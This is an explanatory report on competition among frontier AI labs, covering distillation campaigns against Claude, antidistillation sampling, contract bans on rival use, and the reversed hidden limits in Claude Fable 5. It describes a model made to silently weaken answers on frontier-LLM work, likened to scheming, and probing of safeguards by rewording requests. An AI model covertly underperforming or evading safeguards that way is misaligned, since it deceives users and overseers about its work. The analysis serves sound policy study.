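Mark Zuckerberg argued in the summer of 2026 that any policy slowing American releases, even by a month, could erode American leadership while foreign systems advanced. According to Captain Compliance, he also wanted the government to see new capabilities early so that it could protect critical systems. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States can't pause "because the Chinese won't pause".

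The strength of this objection depends on what a rule delays. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trail American ones by seven months on average. If every American release came out a month later, that gap would shrink to six months and stay there. A limit on using new models for research could shrink the gap much more, because the delays add up. If all work on capabilities stopped for 60 to 90 days with each new generation, the delay over three generations would be six to nine months, about the whole lead. The real loss would be smaller, because researchers could keep working with the previous model while they waited. Zuckerberg's argument is weak against longer testing before release, but stronger against the speed limit that Amodei wants.

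David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry gets rules written to suit itself. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video start-up, argued that the leading labs could end up helping to write rules that make it harder for newcomers to enter, because rules for frontier labs favour companies that can afford many lawyers. Le Pogam also complained that Amodei had written at length about controlling AI without discussing how to control the officials who could switch it off.

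Others thought the plan too weak. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, wants to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control and has proposed a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objected to Anthropic's whole strategy of setting a good example while in the lead, because it also makes other labs speed up and because the practices they copy fall far short of what thezvi thinks superintelligence would need. A lab in second place could set the same example.

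### What the statements are worth as evidence

All these people have something to gain from what they say. A lab leader who says that rivals can't be trusted to slow down has an excuse to carry on and makes their own lab look like the responsible one. Zuckerberg's company would lose money from any delay, and Bessent speaks for a government that wants to beat China.

It is especially hard to tell whether Amodei's request for a law is sincere. Anthropic already waits 14 days and lets evaluators in, so a law requiring both would raise its costs less than those of a rival that does neither. Salop and Scheffman showed that a company can profit from a new rule in that situation. But a lab that sincerely wanted to slow down would ask for the same law, since without one its rivals would overtake it. The parts of the plan that could hurt Anthropic are better evidence of sincerity. One is an agency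 with the power to block models, which Anthropic has good reason to fear after the export controls of 2026.

Statements against a speaker's interest generally deserve more weight. Coxon had just quit and had no obvious reason to defend Anthropic's current safety work. Days after OpenAI released a new model, Pachocki said publicly that the company was losing some of its ability to monitor its models.

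People with opposite aims also describe the same pressure. Zuckerberg and Bessent think slowing down alone would be a mistake, Amodei thinks it can achieve only a little, and Coxon fears that no lab will keep it up, but all four expect a lab or country that slows down alone to lose ground. Their agreement is good evidence that the pressure is widely felt, but weaker evidence that they're right about how much ground a lab would lose. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms can end up racing simply because each expects the other to, so a shared belief in the race may help keep it going.

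OpenAI's pauses in August suggest that a short delay may set a lab back less than people fear. Astra might have come out earlier without them, but it still took the lead on Epoch AI's index in September.

### What 272 experts thought

Most of the people quoted so far work for a lab or a government. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk, and only nine of the experts said they worked at a frontier AI company.

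The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, read each other's anonymous answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. It ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people finished all of them. Participants rated only the risks they said they knew about. 68 people said they knew about "competitive dynamics", which covers companies or states racing in ways that make unsafe releases more likely.

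Each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the next five years. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The experts did this once on the assumption that nobody takes further precautions against AI risks, and once assuming practical and affordable ones:

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe without new precautions | With practical precautions |
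|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

Competitive dynamics had an average severity of 3.49 out of 5 without new precautions, level with the other two risks at the top of the list. The 95% confidence interval for their chance of catastrophe was 12.0% to 21.6%.

The fall from 16.6% to 7% is the difference between two hypothetical futures, not a drop in the experts' worry between rounds. Some experts did change their minds between rounds. One wrote that they had updated their scores after reading the other comments, because severe harm can often be traced back to companies cutting corners or feeling pressure to deploy.

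Saeri and colleagues warn that a risk rated higher at the start has more room to fall. But the rating for competitive dynamics fell by about as many points as the other two, even though it started lower, so the experts may have thought this risk was easier to reduce. One expert suggested that labs could jointly own an insurance company to police each other, with a little encouragement from government. Another was less hopeful and compared AI firms to car and chemical companies that sold products they knew were dangerous.

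These percentages are opinions, and they are probably too high. People who are worried about AI are more likely to answer such a survey, and specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher odds than skilled forecasters do. When the 272 experts each picked the three risks that concerned them most, competitive dynamics wasn't among the five most popular choices. The category is also very broad. One expert included the suicide of a teenager who had confided in a chatbot, arguing that competition pushes companies to keep users talking.

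### Rivals that cooperate, and models that labs hold back

Labs don't always behave as models of AI races predict. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models, with some safeguards switched off, and published the results in August. Anthropic reported that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help with misuse. OpenAI reported that Claude models refused up to 70% of the questions in a test of factual accuracy, while its own o3 and o4-mini answered more and made more mistakes.

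So two close rivals can check each other's safeguards and publish unflattering results without quarrelling. But the exercise delayed no releases, because all of the models were already on sale, and it took little of either company's time. It therefore didn't test whether they would cooperate when they had more to lose by doing so.

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, explaining that the gap between Claude and the best public models was now smaller. Anthropic may have given up an early lead in the market by waiting. It also stopped holding Claude back once rivals had caught up, as both its critics and its defenders would expect.

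In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because the model was so good at hacking. OpenAI later did much the same with GPT-6 Cyber. Such limits protect the public from misuse but don't necessarily slow the race, because the lab can keep using the model for its own research, as Musk pointed out. Anthropic's delay in pretraining its next model is different because it postpones the model itself.

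### What the agreements require

Labs have also made promises together:

| Agreement | Companies | What they promise | Limit on pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, May 2024 | 16 at first, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI | To publish a safety framework, and not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they can't keep within set limits | Only through limits each company sets for itself |
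| White House Accord on Super Intelligence, September 2026 | Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia | Internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor, and oversight by a board committee | None |
| Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, November 2026 | Ten, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft | Outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents | None |

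The White House accord gives the most detail on how a company should check its own work. Its controls have to cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into systems by accident. But it is voluntary and courts can't enforce it, as Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* explains. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord names no common auditor or testing method. Each company can choose its own, so a model that passes at one lab might fail at another.

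At the signing, Trump said of the competition, "You're probably not going to have a second place," according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

Membership is also incomplete. Google and Meta signed the accord but not the Paris Call, and Microsoft did the reverse. Six countries, including France and Canada, joined the Paris Call, but the United States and China did not.

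Labs may be willing to accept a limit on pace even though the accord doesn't include one. Competition law generally forbids rivals to agree among themselves to produce less, and Amodei wrote in September that some kinds of coordination on pace would need government support for legal reasons. The accord does commit the companies to meet regularly and work on common standards, the kind of repeated dealing that Askell and colleagues were hopeful about.

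### Comparisons that could show what competition costs

The effect of competition on a lab is hard to isolate because nobody can watch the same lab build the same model without rivals. If OpenAI tests a model for a week, it might have tested it for a month with less competition, or it might still have decided that a week was enough. The fall from five weeks to five days could have several causes, including better automation, smaller updates and a shortage of staff. Comparing labs doesn't isolate the effect either. The Future of Life Institute's safety index for summer 2026 gave Anthropic a C+ and OpenAI a C, but both face much the same competition, so the difference must come from something else.

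Researchers have worked around this problem in other fields. Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein studied biologists who race to be first to publish the structure of a protein. Scientists finished the most promising structures faster but did them less well. The pattern was much weaker among publicly funded groups, which had less reason to care about being first, and this suggests that the pattern wasn't only due to promising proteins being harder. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues studied the US drug regulator after it began working to deadlines, and found that medicines it approved just before a deadline had more safety problems later. The two studies address whether competition makes people hurry and whether hurrying does harm, and both questions are still open for AI.

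A similar comparison for AI could use releases from a single lab. Suppose the lab spends 20 days on safety tests when no rival has released a model in the past month, and 12 days when one has. Some of that eight-day drop may have nothing to do with rivals, because the models it releases soon after a rival's may be smaller updates that need less testing. But if the time it spends on tests that customers care about, such as reliability at coding, falls only from 20 days to 17 across the same releases, then about five of the eight days were cut from safety testing in particular.

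If some labs join the government's new 30-day review and others don't, researchers could also compare how many serious faults each group finds before and after release. Labs that join may already be more careful, so it would be more useful to compare how much each group's results change once the review starts.

For most of this, a system card would only need to include the dates when each group of testers got the model and finished testing it, and whether the lab changed the model afterwards.

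## Refusing rivals access and fighting model copying

A lab that wants to stay ahead can also make its rivals' work harder by controlling who uses its models and for what. Labs do this openly by setting contract terms, closing accounts and trying to stop rivals from copying their models through distillation.

### What the contracts forbid

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all forbid customers from using their models to build competing ones, but the bans differ in scope. The table compares Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, the May 2025 version of OpenAI's business agreement, and Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026), which applies to software developers.

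| Company | What customers may not do | Exceptions in the clause |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | "build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models" | Anthropic's express approval |
| OpenAI | Use outputs to "develop artificial intelligence models that compete with OpenAI's products and services" | Models for sorting or classifying data that the customer keeps to itself, and customised versions of OpenAI's own models |
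| Google | "develop models that compete with the Services" | None |

Anthropic's ban is the widest because it covers products as well as models. A company that used Claude to build a coding assistant might break the ban without training a model, since Anthropic sells its own coding assistant, Claude Code. Many Anthropic customers sell software that competes with Anthropic to some degree, so Anthropic has a lot of freedom over when to enforce the ban.

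Anthropic's and OpenAI's contracts assign ownership of their models' answers to the customer, so the ban on using them to train a rival model depends on the customer's promise. Someone who buys conversation logs from a customer has made no such promise, though a customer who knowingly sold logs for this purpose would break Anthropic's rule against helping others to compete. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that foreign developers already buy such logs and that this is hard to stop.

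Suing for damages may not be worth much either. Anthropic's terms exclude claims for lost profits and limit most other claims to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. But OpenAI can claim lost profits from a customer who breaks its restrictions, and the limit on total damages doesn't apply if the customer broke them deliberately.

Closing a rival's account is much easier because Anthropic doesn't have to prove a breach. It can suspend a customer as soon as it reasonably believes the customer has broken the rules, and it can end any contract on 30 days' notice without giving a reason.

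### Windsurf and OpenAI lose Claude

In June 2025 Windsurf, a start-up that sells an AI coding tool, lost almost all of its direct access to Anthropic's Claude 3.x models. Days earlier, news had leaked that OpenAI planned to buy Windsurf for a reported $3 billion. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025), Windsurf said it had less than a week's notice. Other suppliers could provide only some of the capacity it needed, so Windsurf stopped offering the models to free and trial users unless they supplied their own access key.

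Windsurf said it had always been willing to pay for the capacity, and warned that Anthropic's conduct would harm others in the industry. It offered its users Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at a 25% discount. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, confirmed that OpenAI's expected purchase of Windsurf was the main reason Anthropic had cut Windsurf's access. "I think it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI," he said. He also mentioned a shortage of computing power.

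Windsurf had lost access to Claude because OpenAI planned to buy it, but the purchase never went through. Cognition, another maker of AI coding tools, bought Windsurf in July, and Windsurf regained access.

On 1 August 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude. Crouse (2025), in *Claude API Controversy*, reports that Anthropic found OpenAI engineers using Claude Code before GPT-5 launched and called this a direct violation of its terms. OpenAI replied that testing other companies' models is standard industry practice and helps improve safety.

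Both companies could be right. The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach* reports that OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools. Such a connection is equally useful for comparing Claude's answers with GPT-5's, which few people would call copying, and for having Claude write code for GPT-5, which Anthropic's terms clearly forbid. Only records of what the engineers asked Claude to do could show how OpenAI used it.

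Anthropic said OpenAI could still use Claude for benchmarking and safety evaluations, and later that month the two companies published their tests of each other's models. The ban therefore allowed safety work, but Anthropic decided what qualified.

### The ban on Chinese-owned companies

Anthropic already refused to sell Claude in China, but Chinese companies could get access through subsidiaries in other countries. In September 2025, Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) closed this route by barring any organisation controlled by companies from unsupported regions, wherever the organisation operates. This includes any organisation that such companies own more than 50% of.

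Anthropic banned China-controlled firms mainly because Chinese law can force companies to share data or help the intelligence services. It also worried that these firms could use Claude for distillation and "compete globally with trusted technology companies" from the United States and its allies. TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025) described the ban as the first by a major American AI company to be based on foreign ownership, and said it could affect revenue by hundreds of millions.

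The rule covers a Chinese-owned bank as well as a Chinese AI lab. A company that only wanted to hold back competing labs would have no reason to refuse the bank's business, so the rule's breadth and cost support the security explanation. But Anthropic also gave competition as a reason, and the rule serves both aims.

### How large-scale distillation works

Labs routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. A competitor can do the same with someone else's model by sending it a large number of prompts about one skill, keeping the good answers, and training its own model to produce similar ones. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), companies also use Claude in less obvious ways:

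- They give Claude a finished answer and ask it to write out the reasoning that might have led there. The copy then learns the steps as well as the result.
- They ask Claude to grade their own model's answers, and reward that model for high grades during training.
- They have Claude write tens of thousands of new tasks for their model to practise on.

Copying a model by training on its answers can be cheap. If a company collected 16 million answers averaging 2,000 tokens (the word fragments in which labs measure text), they would cost about $1.3 million at Claude Fable 5.2's price of $40 per million output tokens. The company would also pay for the prompts and for training the copy.

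Companies without permission to use Claude buy access from resellers, who run large networks of fraudulent accounts. Anthropic found one network that ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of ordinary customers. When Anthropic closed one account, another took its place.

A single account may look harmless. In the campaigns Anthropic described in February 2026, each account averaged about 700 exchanges, a number a keen programmer could easily reach in a few weeks. Anthropic looks for patterns across accounts, such as shared payment methods, synchronised timing, and thousands of near-identical prompts about the same narrow skill. It compares internet addresses and other technical records to identify the company behind the accounts, sometimes with help from other firms that have seen the same users.

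### The accusations against Chinese labs

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude:

| Lab | Exchanges | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, and acceptable replies to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agents, coding, data analysis and computer vision |
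| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding agents and the use of software tools |

DeepSeek was the best known of the three but accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected almost half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

OpenAI had made a similar complaint eleven days earlier in a letter to a US House committee on competition with China. In the letter, quoted in Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on what American labs had developed. It said Chinese companies had moved on from extracting a model's reasoning to longer processes that generate training data, clean it and teach a model which answers to prefer.

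In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI backed the labs in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), which added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the list. The agencies said the six companies had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

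The three labs Anthropic named had not replied when Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts* first reported the accusations. The Chinese government later rejected the American claims and promised "countermeasures" if the United States used those claims as a pretext to contain Chinese AI, according to Tom's Hardware.

The evidence that copying took place is stronger than the evidence that it explains the Chinese labs' progress. The agencies called distillation the core of these companies' strategy. Anthropic's head of threat intelligence told Fox News that the gains were "substantial" but that the company couldn't measure them precisely. The number of exchanges shows how hard a lab tried to copy Claude, but not how much its model improved. To measure the improvement, someone would have to train the same model with and without the copied answers and compare the results.

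### Rivals share what they know about copying

In April 2026, Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reported that the three labs were using the Frontier Model Forum to warn each other about distillation. They and Microsoft had set up the Forum, a non-profit body for the industry, three years earlier. OpenAI confirmed that the labs were sharing information, while the other two labs and the Forum declined to comment.

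The labs' information sharing resembles that in cybersecurity, where companies routinely warn each other about attackers. A network that Anthropic blocks may move to OpenAI's models the next day, so each lab benefits from knowing what the others have seen. Trump administration officials have said they are open to the idea.

Sharing remained limited because the companies weren't sure what competition law allowed. Passing on the technical traces of a fraudulent account carries little legal risk, but if three competing labs agreed not to sell to a fourth, that could be an illegal boycott, even though each could probably refuse on its own.

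### Answers that make a bad teacher

A lab can block distillers only after finding them. It could instead alter its model's answers so that they remain useful to a reader but make poor training material. Researchers tried this on image classifiers before chatbots. In 2020 Tribhuvanesh Orekondy, Bernt Schiele and Mario Fritz changed the probabilities a classifier reports, within set limits, so that a copy trained on them would learn incorrectly.

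In *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025), Yash Savani and colleagues adapted the idea to the reasoning that language models write. A model chooses each token from candidates with different probabilities. The method estimates how much each candidate would help a model trained on it, then makes the less helpful ones more likely. Suppose a model would write the next step one way 60% of the time and another, equally correct way 40% of the time. If the second way is less useful for training a copy and the method quadruples its weight, the model will choose it 73% of the time.

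In Savani and colleagues' tests, models trained on the altered reasoning did much worse than those trained on ordinary reasoning. But the more strongly a lab applies the method, the more often its own model makes mistakes.

Copiers can also adapt. In 2021 Haoyu Ma and colleagues trained an image classifier so that models trained on its outputs would learn poorly, but a year later Surgan Jandial and colleagues found ways to learn from it anyway. The US agencies reported that Chinese companies already use elaborate quality checks to detect countermeasures in the answers they collect. If a company finds one lab's answers unreliable, it can discard them and use another lab's.

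### Defences in the products on sale

Anthropic said in February 2026 that it was developing safeguards to make Claude's outputs less useful for distillation without making them worse for legitimate customers. This could mean altering answers or taking simpler measures, such as hiding part of the reasoning. In June, its system card for Claude Fable 5 said that its interventions against distillation would be visible to users, unlike the limits it was placing on some AI research requests (quoted in Willison, 2026).

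By November, Anthropic was reporting that its techniques had cut the data distillers collected by 90% to 99%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*. This figure covers only the amount of data, so it doesn't show whether Anthropic also altered any of it. A 99% cut to 16 million exchanges would still leave 160,000, roughly the number Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek.

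One defence is easier to examine because developers have to work around it. When Claude reasons before answering, the developer's software receives a record of the reasoning and sends it back with the next message. Distillers had learned to edit the rest of the conversation to get Claude to reveal more of its reasoning. On Fable 5.2, Claude accepts the record only if the earlier conversation is unchanged. Anthropic acknowledges that such edits also have legitimate uses, and offers developers other ways to achieve some of them.

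This makes some extra work for honest developers, but they know about it. An altered answer would be worse for them, and labs would find it hard to alter answers only for distillers. Suppose one account in 1,000 belongs to a distiller, and a detector catches 95% of distillers but also wrongly flags 1% of honest accounts. Out of a million accounts, it flags 950 distillers and 9,990 honest users, so 91% of the people who get altered answers are honest. To bring that share down to about 10%, the detector would have to flag only one honest account in 10,000.

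Even if the final answer is correct, the changes could mislead someone who reads the reasoning to check it or a researcher who studies it for signs of bad intentions.

### Protecting investment, safety or market share

Labs reasonably complain that being copied costs them money. They spend billions of dollars developing a model, and a competitor that gets some of its abilities for a few million can undercut them. An anonymous source in a Hindustan Times report said US officials estimate that unauthorised distillation costs billions of dollars in profit a year.

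But the labs built their own models partly from books and web pages whose owners hadn't given permission, as Computer Weekly and Tom's Hardware point out. Fortune (2026) asked where illicit copying ends and standard practice begins. American developers also learn from Chinese models. According to a South China Morning Post report cited by Tom's Hardware, the American company Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and other models to generate early training data for its Inkling model. This is different from using fraudulent accounts, because Moonshot lets anyone download Kimi, but it shows that training on a competitor's outputs is not unusual in itself.

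The safety argument against model copying is that a copy may have the original's abilities without its safeguards. This is plausible, because a company that trains on millions of Claude's answers about coding will copy its coding skills but few of its refusals to help with weapons. The added danger depends on which skills the company copies, what safeguards it builds itself, and whether it lets anyone download the model, since users could then remove any safeguards it has.

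However, the contract terms forbid any rival to train on Claude's answers without Anthropic's approval, no matter how careful the rival is about safety. If safeguards were the only concern, Anthropic could offer permission to any company that passed an agreed safety test. The safety argument also doesn't explain the Windsurf case, in which Kaplan gave a competitive reason.

Anthropic's refusals probably didn't set its rivals back much. Windsurf turned to Gemini, and OpenAI released GPT-5 six days after losing access to Claude. A refusal hurts most when the rival has no alternative, as in Salop and Scheffman's account of raising rivals' costs.

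### What competition law requires

Competition law generally lets a company choose its customers. The US Supreme Court confirmed in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004) that this usually applies even to a monopolist. The best-known exception is *Aspen Skiing* (1985). A company that ran three of Aspen's four ski areas ended a joint ticket with the owner of the fourth, then refused to sell its tickets to that rival even at the full retail price. The court thought the company had given up profits to hurt a competitor.

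European law is stricter with dominant companies. Under the *Bronner* judgment of 1998, a dominant company may have to supply a rival if the rival can't do without the product, a refusal would probably eliminate the rival as a competitor, and the company has no good reason to refuse. In 2025 the EU's Court of Justice relaxed this test in a case about Google's Android Auto. If a dominant company has built a platform for others to use, shutting out a competitor can be illegal even if the competitor could survive without access, though the company can still refuse on grounds such as security. Because labs sell access to their models for other companies to build on, this judgment might apply to a lab that became dominant.

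Windsurf's position partly resembled that of the rival in the Aspen case, because Windsurf was an existing customer that offered to pay. But Anthropic was far from a monopoly and was short of computing power, and Windsurf could buy from Google. A refusal would be legally riskier for a lab with a long lead, and it would also do the most harm coming from such a lab.

No authority is publicly known to have ordered a frontier lab to sell its model to a competitor. The closest action by a competition authority concerned access to users. *AI providers have already used their control over access* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), a newsletter article that credits ChatGPT-6 as its writer, describes how Meta changed the terms on which other companies' AI assistants could reach people through WhatsApp. The European Commission ordered Meta to restore their access on the earlier terms while it investigated. In the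 United States, the Federal Trade Commission studied partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers and found that they could make switching suppliers more expensive.

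## The hidden limits in Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, then the most capable model available to the public. Anthropic disclosed in the system card that people who asked for help with building frontier language models would get weaker answers. Unlike an account ban or a contract term, this limit would be hidden from users when it applied. Within about two days, after widespread protest, the company apologised and made the limit visible.

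### What the system card disclosed

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers two versions of one model. Mythos 5 went to a small number of vetted partners, and Fable 5, which has extra safeguards, went to everyone else. The launch announcement named three areas the safeguards covered: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. A classifier, a separate AI system for screening, would pass suspicious requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user would see a notice.

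A fourth area appeared only in the system card: the development of frontier large language models (LLMs), the kind of model that Claude is. Anthropic gave three examples of the work it meant:

- pretraining pipelines, which prepare the data for pretraining and run it
- distributed training infrastructure, which spreads one training run across thousands of chips
- the design of AI chips

The passage was near the front of the card, but the card is 319 pages long. A LessWrong essay, *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards*, called the announcement misleading because it listed the areas covered and promised that users would know whenever a safeguard was triggered, but left out the one area where they wouldn't.

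Anthropic has since replaced the original wording, but Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes it. The new safeguards "will not be visible to the user", and Fable 5 would go on answering instead of handing the request to Opus. Anthropic named three methods for making the answers less effective:

- Prompt modification changes the request before the model reads it, for instance by adding an instruction to give only general advice.
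- Steering vectors change the model's internal state while it writes. A model represents text as long lists of numbers. Researchers can compare the lists for texts that show some trait with the lists for texts that don't, and the average difference gives a direction, v, that stands for the trait. Replacing the model's internal state h with h + αv strengthens the trait if α is positive and weakens it if α is negative.
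- Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small add-on and leaves the rest of the model alone. A table of 10,000 by 10,000 weights contains 100 million numbers, while a typical add-on for it might contain 160,000. A lab can train an add-on that makes the model worse at one kind of work and switch it on only for certain requests.

Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. That 0.03% is an average over all of Claude's users, most of whom never train a model. If the affected organisations used Claude as much as the average customer, they would produce at most 0.1% of the traffic, so roughly 30% or more of their requests would be limited. If they used it ten times as much, the figure could be as low as 3%. In either case, the limits would have affected a lab that built language models far more than the average suggests,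 but the lab would not have noticed because Anthropic hid them.

### Why Anthropic wanted a limit

Anthropic's terms already banned using Claude to build competing models, but the ban works only on customers who follow it. Anthropic wrote in the card that a technical limit would avoid helping the developers most willing to break the rule. According to thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic later explained that it was mainly worried about foreign adversaries, and banning individual accounts does little to stop them.

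The underlying worry, set out in section 6.1 of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, was that even if Anthropic kept the direct risks from its own models low, it might be helping other developers build equally dangerous systems with weaker safeguards. The report listed three ways this could happen: rivals could distil Anthropic's models, they could learn how to improve their own from leaks or from studying Claude, and Anthropic's commercial success could draw more money and chips into the industry.

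In June, Anthropic added a further concern, that a rival could simply ask Claude to do its engineering. It cited the ability of recent models to speed up their own development. Anthropic had published an essay on this ability, *When AI builds itself*, in the week before the release, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*.

Elsewhere in the card, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 was not close to replacing its research scientists and had not doubled the pace of its AI progress. A limit could still be justified, because a model that made research even 1.3 times as fast would be very useful to a competitor.

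Anthropic also said it was unsure whether faster AI development was bad. In a footnote to section 6.1, it gave three reasons speed could raise the risk: researchers would have less time to study models that are capable enough to learn from but not yet dangerous, labs would have fewer chances to improve their safeguards, and the rest of the world would have less time to adapt and regulate.

It then gave three reasons why speed could lower the risk. Democracies might keep their lead over authoritarian states. Advanced AI would be more likely to come from today's training methods, which Anthropic thinks are less prone to producing dangerous goals than some alternatives. Advanced AI would also arrive before computing hardware became extremely plentiful, after which progress could be even more sudden.

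A limit on other developers fits this list poorly. Anthropic kept using the model for its own research, so the most advanced AI would arrive about as soon as it would have anyway, and regulators would gain little time. The limit applied to American labs as well as Chinese ones, so it wasn't designed to protect the lead of democracies either. The best justification for it is the narrower one that it might, for a while, reduce the number of labs with dangerous models and poor safeguards. This is a mild version of the safety argument for slowing rivals, and it only works if the rivals are less careful than Anthropic.

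### Why Anthropic hid it

Anthropic gave a practical reason for the secrecy in its apology, which thezvi quotes. People can probe a visible safeguard by rewording a request until the notice goes away. The LessWrong essay notes that the UK's AI Security Institute has published a method that automates this and has used it to defeat Anthropic's classifiers. If attackers see only a slightly worse answer, they will find it much harder to tell whether each attempt worked.

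A visible safeguard therefore needs a wider margin than a hidden one and will catch more harmless requests. Anthropic also wanted to release the model quickly, and a visible safeguard would have taken longer to get right.

The essay asks why, if secrecy works so well, Anthropic didn't use it against cyberattacks, where the stakes seem higher. One reader thought Chinese labs would spend a few hours working out the pattern and treat the weakened answers as refusals. Another doubted this, because a lab that had never seen the model at full strength would have nothing to compare the weakened answers with.

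A lab could still look for the hidden limits by comparing Fable 5 with Opus 4.8. If Fable gave much better answers on ordinary programming but no better ones on pretraining, the lab would have good reason to suspect a limit. The comparison would take many carefully graded answers, which would be too expensive for a graduate student but not for a large lab, so the secrecy probably worked best against the people Anthropic had least reason to fear.

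### The reaction

Goldman (2026) collected the main criticisms in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Nathan Lambert, who builds open AI models, called it "appalling" to lose access in an underhand way to the best models for his work, and thought this made Anthropic look anti-science. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, wrote that the policy greatly strengthened the argument that labs use AI safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. The criticism was awkward for Anthropic because some of the critics usually agree with it about safety.

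Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, criticized the logic of the limit. He argued that Anthropic, the leading lab, was allowing itself to use its best model for frontier research while holding others back, so the frontier would keep advancing and the imbalance of power would grow. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic employee, worried about how the limit would affect researchers who build AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease. Willison disliked the idea of a model silently corrupting its replies to slow down research that might conflict with Anthropic's goals.

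The limit itself had defenders, though hardly anyone outside Anthropic defended keeping it secret. thezvi thought Anthropic had every right not to help others build frontier models, whether its motive was safety, competition or both. Users who disliked Fable's restrictions could keep using Opus 4.8 on the same terms as before.

But thezvi agreed with the critics about the secrecy. The limit might affect only 0.03% of traffic, but far more people would worry that it was affecting them and suspect it whenever an answer about machine learning looked odd. The LessWrong author reported this worry among friends who did safety research. Almost none could tell whether their work counted as frontier development, so they hesitated to use Fable 5 at all.

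The essay also compared the hidden limit with scheming, in which an AI appears to help while secretly pursuing another goal. Safety researchers usually worry that a model will scheme on its own initiative. Here a lab was instructing a well-controlled model to underperform without telling the user, who would find this hard to distinguish from scheming. This also makes it harder to test models for sabotage, because a weak answer could result from the lab's instructions.

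### The apology and the visible switch

Anthropic told Fortune on 10 June that it would make the safeguards visible. "We made the wrong tradeoff, and we apologize for not getting the balance right," a spokesperson said, according to Goldman. On 11 June the company revised the system card and recorded the change in its list of corrections.

Under the revised policy, Claude's apps automatically pass a flagged request to the latest Opus model and tell the user. Developers who connect their own software to Claude get a refusal with a reason, unless they have chosen to have Opus answer instead. thezvi gave Anthropic an A+ for the speed of the reversal and a B- for the explanation, which didn't take enough responsibility for the mistake.

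Anthropic warned that more harmless requests would now trigger the safeguard. This soon happened to one LessWrong reader, when Fable switched to Opus while checking possibly incorrect mathematics in a machine-learning paper. The reader said that the answer was good and that they wouldn't have noticed the switch without the notification.

That user was lucky, because the switch can make results much worse on harder work. On the hardest part of FrontierCode, a set of programming tasks taken from real projects, Fable 5 scored 29.3% and Opus 4.8 scored 13.4%.

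The visible limits may still have served Anthropic's purpose. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said in the South China Morning Post's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 curbs create new hurdles* that Chinese developers might now find it "nearly impossible" to use the latest Claude to speed up their own models. If his prediction was right, Anthropic did not need to hide the limits.

### What the change left unanswered

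The critics objected to the limit itself, to its being hidden, and to a competitor having set it. The switch to Opus addressed only the secrecy.

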